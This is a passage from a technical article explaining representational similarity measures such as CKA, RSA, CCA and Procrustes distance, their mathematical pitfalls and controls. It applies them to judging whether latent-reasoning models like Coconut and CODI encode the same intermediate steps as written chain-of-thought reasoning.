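$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

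The angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries of the two tables and adding the results. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. So if we write each table as one long list, the first fraction is the usual formula for the cosine of the angle between two lists. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes CKA as the cosine between two centred tables. CKA is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. It can't go below 0, because the numerator of the second fraction is a sum of squares.

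The states in the example already average zero, so we can go straight to the dot products. For problem 1, the rows of the three tables are

$$\text{Written: } (10,\, 8,\, -8,\, -10) \qquad \text{A: } (9,\, 9,\, -9,\, -9) \qquad \text{B: } (10,\, -8,\, 8,\, -10)$$

The second number in the written row, for instance, is the dot product of (3, 1) and (3, −1), which is $9 - 1 = 8$. The other three rows give the same sums as this one, so a single row is enough to find the cosine:

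$$\mathrm{CKA}_A = \frac{90 + 72 + 72 + 90}{\sqrt{328}\,\sqrt{324}} = \frac{324}{326.0} \approx 0.99$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}_B = \frac{100 - 64 - 64 + 100}{\sqrt{328}\,\sqrt{328}} = \frac{72}{328} \approx 0.22$$

We can see why from another form of the formula, which Kornblith and colleagues get by splitting each set of states into independent patterns of variation across the problems:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda^X_i \lambda^Y_j \langle u^X_i, u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

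Each $u$ is a pattern, such as "positive for problems about people, negative for problems about money", and each $\lambda$ is the amount of variation that follows it. In the written reasoner, 36 units of variation follow $s$ and 4 follow $m$. In A the amounts are 36 and 0, and in B they are 4 and 36. The numerator is therefore $36 \times 36 = 1296$ for A and $36 \times 4 + 4 \times 36 = 288$ for B.

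The intermediate value $m$ makes up a tenth of the written reasoner's variation, but it contributes only about 1% of the written table's squared norm (16 out of 1,312) because CKA squares these amounts. A system can therefore drop $m$ entirely and keep almost all of its score, whereas B loses most of its score because $m$ is the largest part of its state.

### Why the two methods give different numbers

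RSA with Euclidean distances and linear CKA use the same information. If $K$ is a table of dot products, the squared distance between states $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this identity to prove that RSA depends only on the dot products. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA and CKA become identical if RSA uses squared distances, centres each table so that every row and column sums to zero, and then compares the tables by their cosine.

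The example shows this. The first row of the written reasoner's distance table is (0, 4, 36, 40). Every row and column of that table averages 20, so centring it subtracts 20 from each entry, which leaves (−20, −16, 16, 20). This is −2 times the row of dot products above. Centring the distance tables for A and B also gives −2 times their dot products, so the factor of −2 cancels out of the cosine.

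B's scores of −0.32 and 0.22 differ because Pearson correlation leaves out the zeros on the diagonal and subtracts one average from everything else, whereas CKA keeps the diagonal and centres every row and column. The cosine of the two distance tables without any centring is 0.65 for B. Williams gives an example with three inputs in which CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA is about 1/3, and no arrangement of the three points in a plane could make uncentred RSA lower. A score of 0.3 may therefore mean some similarity under one convention and the least possible similarity under another, so a study has to report which version it used.

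### What the scores ignore

Linear CKA doesn't change if we rotate or reflect all of one system's states together, because the dot products between them stay the same. Reordering the entries of every state in the same way is a special case. CKA also doesn't change if we multiply all of a system's states by the same positive number, because that number cancels between the numerator and the denominator. RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson or rank correlation is also unchanged by all of these operations.

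Other versions of RSA are sensitive to rotation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that what RSA ignores depends on the distance used. Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally used correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the entries of two states. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that this makes RSA sensitive to rotation. For example, suppose the written reasoner has the states (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both have a larger first entry than second, so with only two entries their correlation is 1 and their correlation distance is 0. Rotating both states by 45 degrees makes them proportional to (2, 4) and (4, 2). Their correlation is then −1 and their correlation distance is 2, the largest possible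 value, although the straight-line distance between them hasn't changed.

CKA and RSA are both sensitive to stretching some directions more than others. We get B from the written reasoner's hidden states by shrinking the first direction to a third of its length and tripling the second. This loses no information, and the next layer could undo the change by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge this argument for ignoring such changes but reject it for two reasons.

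A measure that ignores every invertible linear change becomes useless when each state has at least as many entries as there are problems. A linear map can then turn almost any arrangement of the problems into any other, so the measure gives them all the same score. GPT-2 Small has 768 entries per state, so this would happen in any comparison that used 768 problems or fewer. CKA is less affected, but its standard form gives inflated scores when entries far outnumber problems.

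Their other reason is that the size of a direction is not arbitrary in trained networks. Gradient descent learns from large directions first, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large directions. To test whether this helps in practice, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. With linear CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several versions of an older method, canonical correlation analysis. CKA's advantage was much smaller on Transformers, the family of networks that includes GPT-2, where all the methods found corresponding layers to some degree.

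This is good evidence that CKA can recognise the same layer in two copies of a network, but it doesn't show that a small direction is unimportant to the answer. Of the two quantities in the written reasoner, only the smaller one, $m$, matters to the answer.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) conclude in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure makes little difference on hard enough tasks. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's values into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match. They prove that for certain kinds of network, weak alignment at two neighbouring layers forces strong alignment of every unit that the task uses. But in the main case they treat, strong alignment still allows each unit to have its own scale. The written reasoner and B are strongly aligned in this sense, yet their CKA score is only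 0.22.

### CCA and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores both rotation and unequal stretching. It finds the weighted sum of one system's entries and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly across the problems, then repeats the search for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It finds two perfect correlations between the written reasoner and B, one for $s$ and one for $m$, but only one between the written reasoner and A. CCA therefore correctly ranks B as more similar to the written reasoner than A is. With hundreds of entries and few problems, however, it would find perfect correlations even between unrelated systems.

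Procrustes distance goes the other way and stays close to the raw vectors. It rotates or reflects one set of states to fit the other as well as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\,\|XQ - Y\|_F$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. The result is 2.00 for A, where the only mismatch is the missing $m$, and 5.66 for B. This basic form is sensitive to uniform scaling, so researchers often rescale both sets of states to the same overall size first. The main advantage of Procrustes distance is that it behaves like a real distance, so two systems that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. As Williams and colleagues explain, this isn't true of the usual forms of RSA, CKA or CCA. Researchers need this property if they compare several hidden reasoners with one written reasoner and want to infer how alike the hidden ones are.

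| Measure | A (lacks $m$) | B (has everything) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.99 | −0.32 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| RSA, Kendall's $\tau_A$ | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| CCA, perfect correlations found | 1 | 2 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 2.00 | 5.66 |

### An arrangement of states is not an operation

All these scores compare how a set of problems is arranged at one moment in each system. Researchers have to pick the two moments first, such as the third latent thought at layer 8 and the end of the second written equation at the same layer. A high score means that the two arrangements have nearly the same shape, but it doesn't show how either system produced its arrangement or what the system does next.

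Suppose the next step adds 1 to the subtotal, switching it between even and odd. The written reasoner's states change from $(3s, m)$ to $(3s, -m)$. Now take a hidden reasoner C that starts with the same states but flips the sign of the wrong entry, so its states become $(-3s, m)$. Each of C's states is now the negative of the written reasoner's corresponding state. This is a 180-degree rotation, so the distances and dot products among C's states match those among the written reasoner's, and RSA and CKA are both exactly 1 before and after the step. But C has not updated the subtotal, and if later layers in both systems read the second entry in the same way, C now gets the subtotal wrong on every problem.

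Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, compare the operations themselves. Let $f$ be the rule that takes one system from each state to the next, and let $g$ be the other system's rule. The two systems do the same computation, in this sense, if some one-to-one translation $h$ from the first system's states to the second's satisfies

$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$$

for every state $x$. In other words, taking a step and then translating leads to the same place as translating and then taking a step. The same $h$ has to work before and after the step.

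This condition alone doesn't rule out C. Both systems reverse the sign of one entry and leave the other unchanged, so the translation $h(a, b) = (3b, a/3)$, which swaps the roles of $s$ and $m$, satisfies it. But that translation pairs the written reasoner's state for problem 2, (3, −1), with C's state for problem 3, (−3, 1). C fails once we also require $h$ to pair states from the same problem. Such an $h$ would have to leave the states unchanged before the step and reverse their signs afterwards, and no single translation can do both. RSA and CKA don't detect this failure because they allow a different rotation at each moment.

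B can meet both requirements. If its step turns $(s, 3m)$ into $(s, -3m)$, the translation "divide the first entry by 3 and multiply the second by 3" works both before and after the step, and the two systems follow the same rule despite a CKA of 0.22. A can't meet the first requirement, because no one-to-one translation can match four different states to two.

Applying this test to a real hidden reasoner is much harder than computing CKA. Nobody knows $h$ in advance, and Godara and colleagues tested their method on a simple single-variable equation, with the correct translation among the candidates. In Coconut and CODI, the next latent thought also depends on every earlier position through attention, so the state $x$ would have to include all of those vectors, not only the latest one.

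Computing CKA at every step doesn't solve the problem either, because C would get a perfect score at both of its steps. A hidden reasoner could also score perfectly at every step by going through the right arrangements in the right order while working out each value directly from the question. Its intermediate values would then go unused, like the 16 in the recruitment problem.

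## How RSA and CKA scores mislead

Even a perfect score at every step doesn't show that a hidden reasoner uses its intermediate values. Scores can also be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to reasoning, such as the choice of questions, the number of questions or a single unusual hidden state. Researchers found most of these faults between 2021 and 2024, mainly in image classifiers and brain recordings. Since 2025, researchers have explained some of them mathematically and developed new corrections, and one recent theory implies that the faults should matter less on hard tasks.

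### Similar inputs produce similar states

Two questions with nearly the same wording tend to produce similar hidden states in any network, even an untrained one. RSA and CKA can therefore give a high score to networks that have only their inputs in common.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with ResNet-18, an image classifier. They ruined two copies of a trained network by adding different random numbers to every parameter, then compared the copies' first layers on 20 photographs and got a CKA of 0.99. The intact network and a version trained further on a second collection of photographs had a lower CKA, 0.95, even though these two should detect much the same edges and textures.

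Their correction uses a third table, $K^0$, which holds the similarities between the raw inputs. For each network's own table $K$, they find the multiple of $K^0$ that fits it best and subtract it:

$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle}$$

CKA on the remainder was 0.43 for the ruined networks and 0.72 for the related ones. In the four-problem example from the previous section, subtracting a table that records only the surface feature raises B's CKA from 0.22 to 1 and leaves nothing of A's table to compare.

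The correction works best close to the input. Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on one image collection with a network trained on another, and counted a pair as detected if it scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA detected every pair, while ordinary CKA detected none or 28%, depending on how the team had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, both versions detected almost nothing. This is discouraging for studies of Coconut, whose latent thoughts come from the last layer. It is also less clear what the input table should contain for text, because a table based on shared words would miss the similarity between two questions that use different words but require the same operations.

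Removing the similarity of the inputs doesn't help if the two systems rely on different features that happen to vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the mimic effect. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on the same photographs with one extra pixel, whose position indicated the category. The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified every test image correctly with the pixel and did no better than chance without it.

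Dujmović and colleagues had placed the pixels so that categories with similar states in the first network also had pixels close together. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. When they placed the pixels without regard to the first network's states, the score was much lower, even though the second network used the same kind of shortcut. They also found that a network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as closely as a network that had learned from the photographs themselves.

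The team created these coincidences on purpose, but they argue that ordinary datasets contain similar ones. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships and aeroplanes in all three, so a network that uses only texture can get a high RSA score when compared with one that uses only shape. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* notes that researchers often describe networks with high RSA scores as good models of human vision, even though these networks fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision. Matches like the one between the texture and shape networks could explain this contradiction.

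Arithmetic questions may have the same weakness. Questions with large starting numbers tend to have both large subtotals and large answers, so a hidden reasoner that stores only a rough guess at the answer could score as similar to a written reasoner that stores the subtotal. Researchers can test for this by writing questions in which the subtotal and the answer vary independently, such as several questions with the same subtotal but very different answers. If the score drops sharply on these questions, the original score probably didn't come from a shared subtotal.

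### A few extreme states can decide the score

A single unusual state can make two nearly identical sets of states look unrelated. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. Take a set of hidden states whose average is zero, and make a copy in which some states move a distance $c$ in one direction. Let $S$ be the set of states that stay where they are, and $\rho$ their share of the total. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

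$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation in one direction, as in the previous section, and $D$ estimates how many directions the states effectively spread over. Because CKA subtracts the average, moving one state has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, so the formula also covers a single outlier, with $\rho = 1/n$ for $n$ questions. If $D$ is 100 and the outlier began at a typical distance from the average, the limit for the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K is about 0.008, even though 1,318 of the states are identical in both sets.

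Such a move can be harmless to the network, because it doesn't affect the next layer if it is at right angles to that layer's weights. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and found the boundaries that best separated the classes. They then moved some of the states in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA between the original and altered sets of states fell to about 0, but one linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy. A single state had to move much further to lower CKA by a comparable amount.

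The team also trained a network to produce CKA scores of their choosing while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version whose layers all looked similar to each other reached 85.5%, and one whose layers looked as different as possible reached 85.4%. The team could also make the chart of similarities between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot at about the same accuracy. In the version with similar-looking layers, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. The training did not specify this change, which is the kind the theorem describes.

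Davari and colleagues add that many studies may never meet such changes, and nobody trains a hidden reasoner to produce a chosen CKA map. But they cite earlier work in which a few dominant images accounted for the high similarity between the later layers of large networks. A simple precaution is to remove the questions with the largest hidden states and recompute the score. CODI needs more care because its training directly rewards the hidden mode for matching the written mode at the colon before the answer, so a high CKA at that position may show only that the training worked.

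### Too few questions inflate CKA

Ordinary CKA gives a high score to two sets of unrelated random numbers if each state has many entries and there are few questions. This happens because the diagonal of each table holds every state's dot product with itself, which is always positive. For random states with many entries, it is also far larger than the dot product of two different states. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike.

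Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula for the score of unrelated random data. If both systems have $P$ entries per state and there are $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

With the 768 entries of GPT-2 Small, this gives:

| Questions | CKA between unrelated random states |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 |
| 768 | 0.50 |
| 1,319 (the GSM8K test set) | 0.37 |
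| 10,000 | 0.07 |

Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 entries per state, so its figure for the GSM8K test set would be 0.61. Real hidden states vary mostly in fewer directions, which reduces the inflation. The formula still shows why a CKA of 0.4 or 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own.

Debiased CKA solves this problem by leaving out the diagonals. It first replaces every other entry of each table with

$$K'_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{r_i + r_j}{N-2} + \frac{s}{(N-1)(N-2)}$$

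Here $r_i$ is the sum of row $i$ and $s$ is the sum of the whole table, both excluding the diagonal. This step subtracts the averages without bringing the diagonal back in. The score is the cosine between the two adjusted tables, again excluding their diagonals. It averages about 0 for unrelated data and, unlike ordinary CKA, can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. Then they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, which should destroy any real match. For magnetic recordings from outside the head, ordinary CKA was just as high after shuffling as before, so the apparent match had nothing to do with the pictures. Debiased CKA was zero in both cases. For brain scans, debiased CKA showed a small match that disappeared after shuffling.

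Debiasing doesn't help with the other faults. In the four-problem example, it lowers B's score from 0.22 to −0.32 and leaves A's at 0.99.

It can also give a score that is too low if researchers record only some of the entries in each state. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the expected score is then roughly the true score multiplied by

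$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{D_a-1}{Q_a}\right)\left(1+\frac{D_b-1}{Q_b}\right)}}$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded entries and $D_a$ and $D_b$ measure the spread of the two sets of states, as $D$ did above. In one of their artificial examples, the true CKA is 1 and the states spread evenly over 300 directions. Recording 200 entries from each system would give a debiased score of only about 0.40. The team's corrected estimator also leaves out the terms in which an entry is paired with itself. Neuroscientists need this correction because they can record only a small fraction of the cells in a brain region. People who study language models can record every entry, so they need it only if they keep a subset to save memory.

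The wording of each question adds random variation of its own. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, measured this effect by comparing an image model with 16 language models that read captions of the same images or video clips. Different captions of one scene mention different details, so each caption's state is the scene's average state plus a deviation. If the deviations in the two systems are unrelated,

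$$\text{observed CKA} = \mathrm{CKA}^* \times A_x \times A_y, \qquad A = \frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B + W/r\|_F}$$

Here $\mathrm{CKA}^*$ is the score for the average states, $B$ describes how those states vary between scenes, $W$ describes the deviations, and $r$ is the number of captions averaged per scene. Each factor $A$ is at most 1, so the deviations can only lower the score. They can also change which model scores higher. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every seven-billion-parameter model on single captions, but after the correction it scored lower than one family of language models on the video clips.

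For hidden reasoners, several paraphrases of each question would replace the several captions. The two reasoners would need different paraphrases, because deviations caused by the same wording would be related. The written reasoner's output also varies because it can write out several valid solutions to the same question.

A score can also depend on which questions are sampled. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images, but a version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbours still varied slightly across subsets of 30,000. The GSM8K test set is much smaller, so a study that uses it should compute the score on many subsets and report the range.

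### Changes in behaviour that the scores miss

Even a score that correctly measures how similar two sets of states are may pick up differences that don't affect behaviour, or miss ones that do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed judging similarity measures the way doctors judge a diagnostic test. A good measure should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what the network can do, and specific, ignoring changes that don't.

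They tested specificity on pairs of models from BERT, a family of language models from 2018. The models in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. A weighted version of CCA failed because it scored the seventh layers of two such models as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer within one model. CKA did much better on this test.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the last-layer states of a BERT model, which have 768 entries like GPT-2 Small's, starting with the directions along which the states varied least. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on what was left to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They also recorded when each measure's difference score between the reduced and original states first exceeded its score between two models with different starting weights.

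| Measure | Share of directions deleted before it noticed | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the useful information had gone before the CKA score showed anything unusual. By then, only about 23 of the 768 directions were left. If a hidden reasoner stores a subtotal in one of the smaller directions, that subtotal could disappear without visibly changing the score.

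Ding and colleagues also tested whether the measures predict how differently models behave on unfamiliar inputs. They used 100 BERT models with the same pretraining, fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. The rank correlation between the measured differences and the differences in accuracy was 0.57 for weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. When the pretraining also started from different weights, no measure had a correlation above 0.25 on either of two further tests. A high CKA on GSM8K would therefore be weak evidence that a hidden and a written reasoner fail on the same unfamiliar questions.

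No measure was best in every comparison. CKA was best at tracking differences between layers, and Procrustes distance was the most consistent overall. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark with public code and models, extends this way of testing measures against known differences between networks. It can help researchers choose a measure, but the choice still depends on which differences matter to their study.

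### Easy features take up most of the variation

CKA's neglect of small directions can hide important information, because how much of a network's variation a feature takes up depends partly on how easy the feature is to learn. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of varying difficulty. Easy features could be computed by simple addition of the inputs, while hard ones were whether the sum of several inputs was odd or even. When measured with RSA, two networks that both computed odd-or-even features were less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

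In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that networks tend to favour whatever they learn first, which is usually the simple features. Making a feature more common in the training data can have a similar effect by changing the order of learning. The second is that a hard feature can have several representations that discard different information, so they cannot be translated into one another.

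An invented example shows how RSA scores can mislead. Two networks take inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and compute whether their sum is odd. Network 1 has one unit for "only $a$" and one for "only $b$", and adds them. Network 2 has one unit for "at least one" and one for "both", and subtracts the second from the first.

| $a, b$ | Network 1 | Network 2 | Sum is odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
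| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | No |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Yes |

Network 1 represents the first two cases identically, and Network 2 represents the last two identically. With squared distances and Pearson correlation, their RSA score is −1, the lowest possible. A third network that stores only $a$, and so can't solve the task, scores 0 against both. RSA therefore rates Networks 1 and 2, which both solve the task, as less similar to each other than either is to the network that fails. Their intermediate steps differ, so we might still call them different algorithms, but nothing about them justifies scoring them as opposites.

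A question's topic and the size of its numbers are easy to extract from the text, while a subtotal has to be computed. If Lampinen and colleagues' results carry over to hidden reasoning, subtotals will tend to account for little of the variation in either reasoner's representations, and RSA and CKA scores will mostly reflect how similarly the two reasoners represent the question's text.

### The same function with different states

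Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that what a network computes and how it arranges its hidden states can come apart even in the simplest networks. They study networks with two layers and no nonlinearity, in which the hidden state is $h = W_1x$ and the output is $y = W_2h$. An adjusted second layer can undo any invertible change $G$ to the hidden states, not only the rotations discussed earlier:

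$$W_2W_1x = (W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x$$

Every hidden state changes from $h$ to $Gh$ while the outputs stay the same, but the RSA and CKA scores can fall a long way if $G$ stretches some directions more than others. Conversely, two networks with the same $W_1$ and different $W_2$ have identical hidden states and a CKA of 1, but compute different functions. Braun and colleagues found the same mismatch between scores and function in simulations of nonlinear networks.

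They also found a limit to it. Networks whose outputs are robust to small random changes in their weights have much less freedom in how they arrange their states. A network with one hidden unit shows why. Let $h = gx$ and $y = (a/g)h$, so that the output is $ax$ whatever $g$ is. If both weights suffer random errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and $x$ has variance 1, the expected squared error in the output is approximately

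$$\sigma^2\left(g^2 + \frac{a^2}{g^2}\right)$$

This is smallest when $g^2 = |a|$. In a robust network, the size of a quantity in the hidden state therefore reflects how strongly the output depends on it, and a quantity that does not affect the output ($a = 0$) disappears. Large directions are the important ones in such networks, so RSA and CKA make a useful comparison.

Researchers could test whether a hidden reasoner is robust in this sense by adding small random numbers to its weights and measuring how much accuracy it loses. But even a robust reasoner might not behave like the one-unit network, because a latent thought has to serve several later steps as well as the answer.

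### Does a hard task force networks to align?

Yamins and Nayebi give the strongest reason to think that separate networks will end up alike. Their contravariance theory starts from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Networks can solve an easy task such as modular addition with different algorithms, such as Clock and Pizza, but a very hard task might have only one solution.

The theory defines the difficulty of a task at a given layer, $m$, as the smallest number of units in that layer that a network of a particular design must use to solve it. In the simplest case, a unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. Such a unit counts as used if its input is negative on some examples and positive on others, and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. If a layer has $d$ units, and two networks are weakly aligned (related by a linear map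 plus a constant) both there and at the next layer, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units match one to one between the networks, apart from differences of scale.

A second theorem works backwards from a match at the final layer to show that each earlier layer must match too, without assuming that the hidden layers are aligned. It also requires that the networks be minimal, with no redundant units in any layer, and that their weights fall outside a set of special cases that randomly chosen weights would almost never hit. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it could favour the special cases, although they see no reason to expect this. When the match at the final layer is only approximate, the possible error can grow with each layer further back.

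Some evidence supports the general idea. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study in which harder tasks made separately trained recurrent networks behave more alike internally, even as their weights became more different. They also cite a comparison of several dozen language models in which layers at the same relative depth arranged their inputs similarly.

Current hidden reasoners fit the theorems' conditions poorly. Both theorems concern networks that solve the task, but the GPT-2 versions of Coconut, CODI and the written reasoner all get fewer than half of the GSM8K questions right. ProsQA doesn't force a model to reason in steps, since GPT-2 gets 76% right by answering directly. Minimality is also doubtful, because GPT-2 learned to predict web text before it saw either dataset, so much of the network may be redundant for arithmetic. On logical problems, the latent thoughts can also go unused.

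Yamins and Nayebi suggest that large language models may use a good share of their units, because predicting all kinds of text is a broad task. That could well make two models align, but the alignment would come from the shared task of reading and writing English and wouldn't have to extend to the steps of an arithmetic problem.

Another obstacle is that the theorems compare two networks on the same inputs. A written reasoner and a hidden reasoner start from the same question, but the written reasoner then also receives its own text, one token at a time. Its choice of each token is an abrupt step that the theorems don't cover.

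The theory also offers less support for RSA and CKA than for comparisons that fit a linear map. Suppose two networks contain the same units, except that one has ten copies of a unit that appears only once in the other. A linear map can allow for the copies, but RSA and CKA give that unit extra weight. Yamins and Nayebi show that such redundancy can make the raw scores arbitrarily low for networks that do the same thing, and they propose ways to remove it before scoring. They also prove that a nearly perfect CKA score guarantees a good match after rotation and rescaling. A very high score is therefore more informative than a low one, although a good overall match can still miss one small direction.

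In transformers such as GPT-2, researchers usually compare hidden states from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. The theory predicts that a linear map can relate the two networks' residual streams, but not that their individual entries will match. Looking for matching units makes sense only inside the layers, in the attention operation and the small network that follows it.

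### Controls for a credible score

An RSA or CKA score comparing hidden and written reasoning means little until we know what the same calculation gives for two systems with no real similarity and for two that are as alike as they could reasonably be. Debiased CKA should be the default, including for every comparison below.

Shuffling gives the lowest baseline. Researchers keep one reasoner's states in order, pair them with the other's states for randomly chosen questions, and repeat this many times. The real score should lie well above the range of shuffled scores. But shuffling also destroys any similarity that comes from the wording of the questions, so this control alone would not have caught the ruined image classifiers. A stricter version shuffles only among questions that share a template and a number of steps, so the paired questions have roughly the same wording and only their particular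 values differ.

A network with random weights, as in Cui and colleagues' experiments, shows how much similarity comes from the inputs. For Coconut and CODI, researchers need to compare against both this network and the original GPT-2 or Llama, before it learned to reason in latent thoughts, feeding its hidden states back in the same way. If the original model matches the written reasoner as well as Coconut does, the similarity comes from ordinary language training.

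To set a ceiling for similarity scores, researchers train the written reasoner twice with different random seeds and compare the two runs at the same positions. Ding and colleagues used such pairs to decide how large a difference had to be to count, and Dujmović and colleagues used normally trained pairs to judge how high an RSA score could go. Two runs that start from the same pretrained GPT-2 will be more alike than two networks trained from scratch, so the ceiling has to come from runs with the same starting point as the hidden reasoner. Model size can also affect scores. Kutlu reports that Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that common measures give inflated scores to wider and deeper models, and that they proposed a correction based on shuffling.

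These invented results show how much the controls can change the meaning of a score:

| Comparison (debiased CKA) | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoner and written reasoner | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The same, with questions shuffled | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Original model and written reasoner | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Two runs of the written reasoner | 0.95 | 0.75 |

In Study 1, training on latent thoughts barely increased the similarity, which remains far below the ceiling. In Study 2, the hidden reasoner is nearly as close to the written one as a second written reasoner would be.

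Even Study 2 could miss a subtotal in a small direction, so it needs a version of Ding and colleagues' deletion test. Researchers would find the direction in the written reasoner's states that best predicts the subtotal, delete it and recompute the score. If the score stays at 0.70, they can't use it to determine whether the hidden reasoner has worked out the subtotal.

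## What CKA has shown about hidden and written steps

Few researchers have used CKA to compare hidden reasoning with written reasoning. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with three to eight billion parameters, and concluded that latent thoughts are compressed, faithful encodings of written steps. By "faithful" they mean that a latent thought contains the content of the written step, but their experiments suggest that the answer mostly doesn't depend on that content.

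### How the comparison worked

Chang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set and recorded six latent thoughts for each. For the written steps, they gave an equivalent model the reference solution instead of letting it write its own, and recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each step. They therefore compared the latent thoughts with the hidden states of a model reading a solution it might not have written.

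Six latent thoughts rarely line up with the steps of a solution, so the team averaged neighbouring ones. If $K(t)$ is the block of latent thoughts assigned to step $t$, the vector that stands for the step is

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{|K(t)|}\sum_{k \in K(t)} z_k$$

They call the assignment heuristic and don't give the rule.

They then ran three tests. They first computed linear CKA between these averages and the written-step states, and they describe the scores as strong. Next, they trained a linear map from each average to the matching written-step state, which raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 compared with no map. Finally, they passed each average through the model's output layer and compared the top-scoring token with the written step, which gave an accuracy of 0.38.

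The paper gives one result per test and doesn't separate Coconut from CODI or one model from another. Separate results for the two methods would have been useful, because only CODI's training rewards similarity to written reasoning.

### Why the three tests are weak evidence

The CKA score has no baseline, and it comes from only 64 reasoning steps. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) gives a formula for the linear CKA to expect after randomly relabelling one system's items. In terms of $D$, the effective number of directions from the previous section, it becomes

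$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}$$
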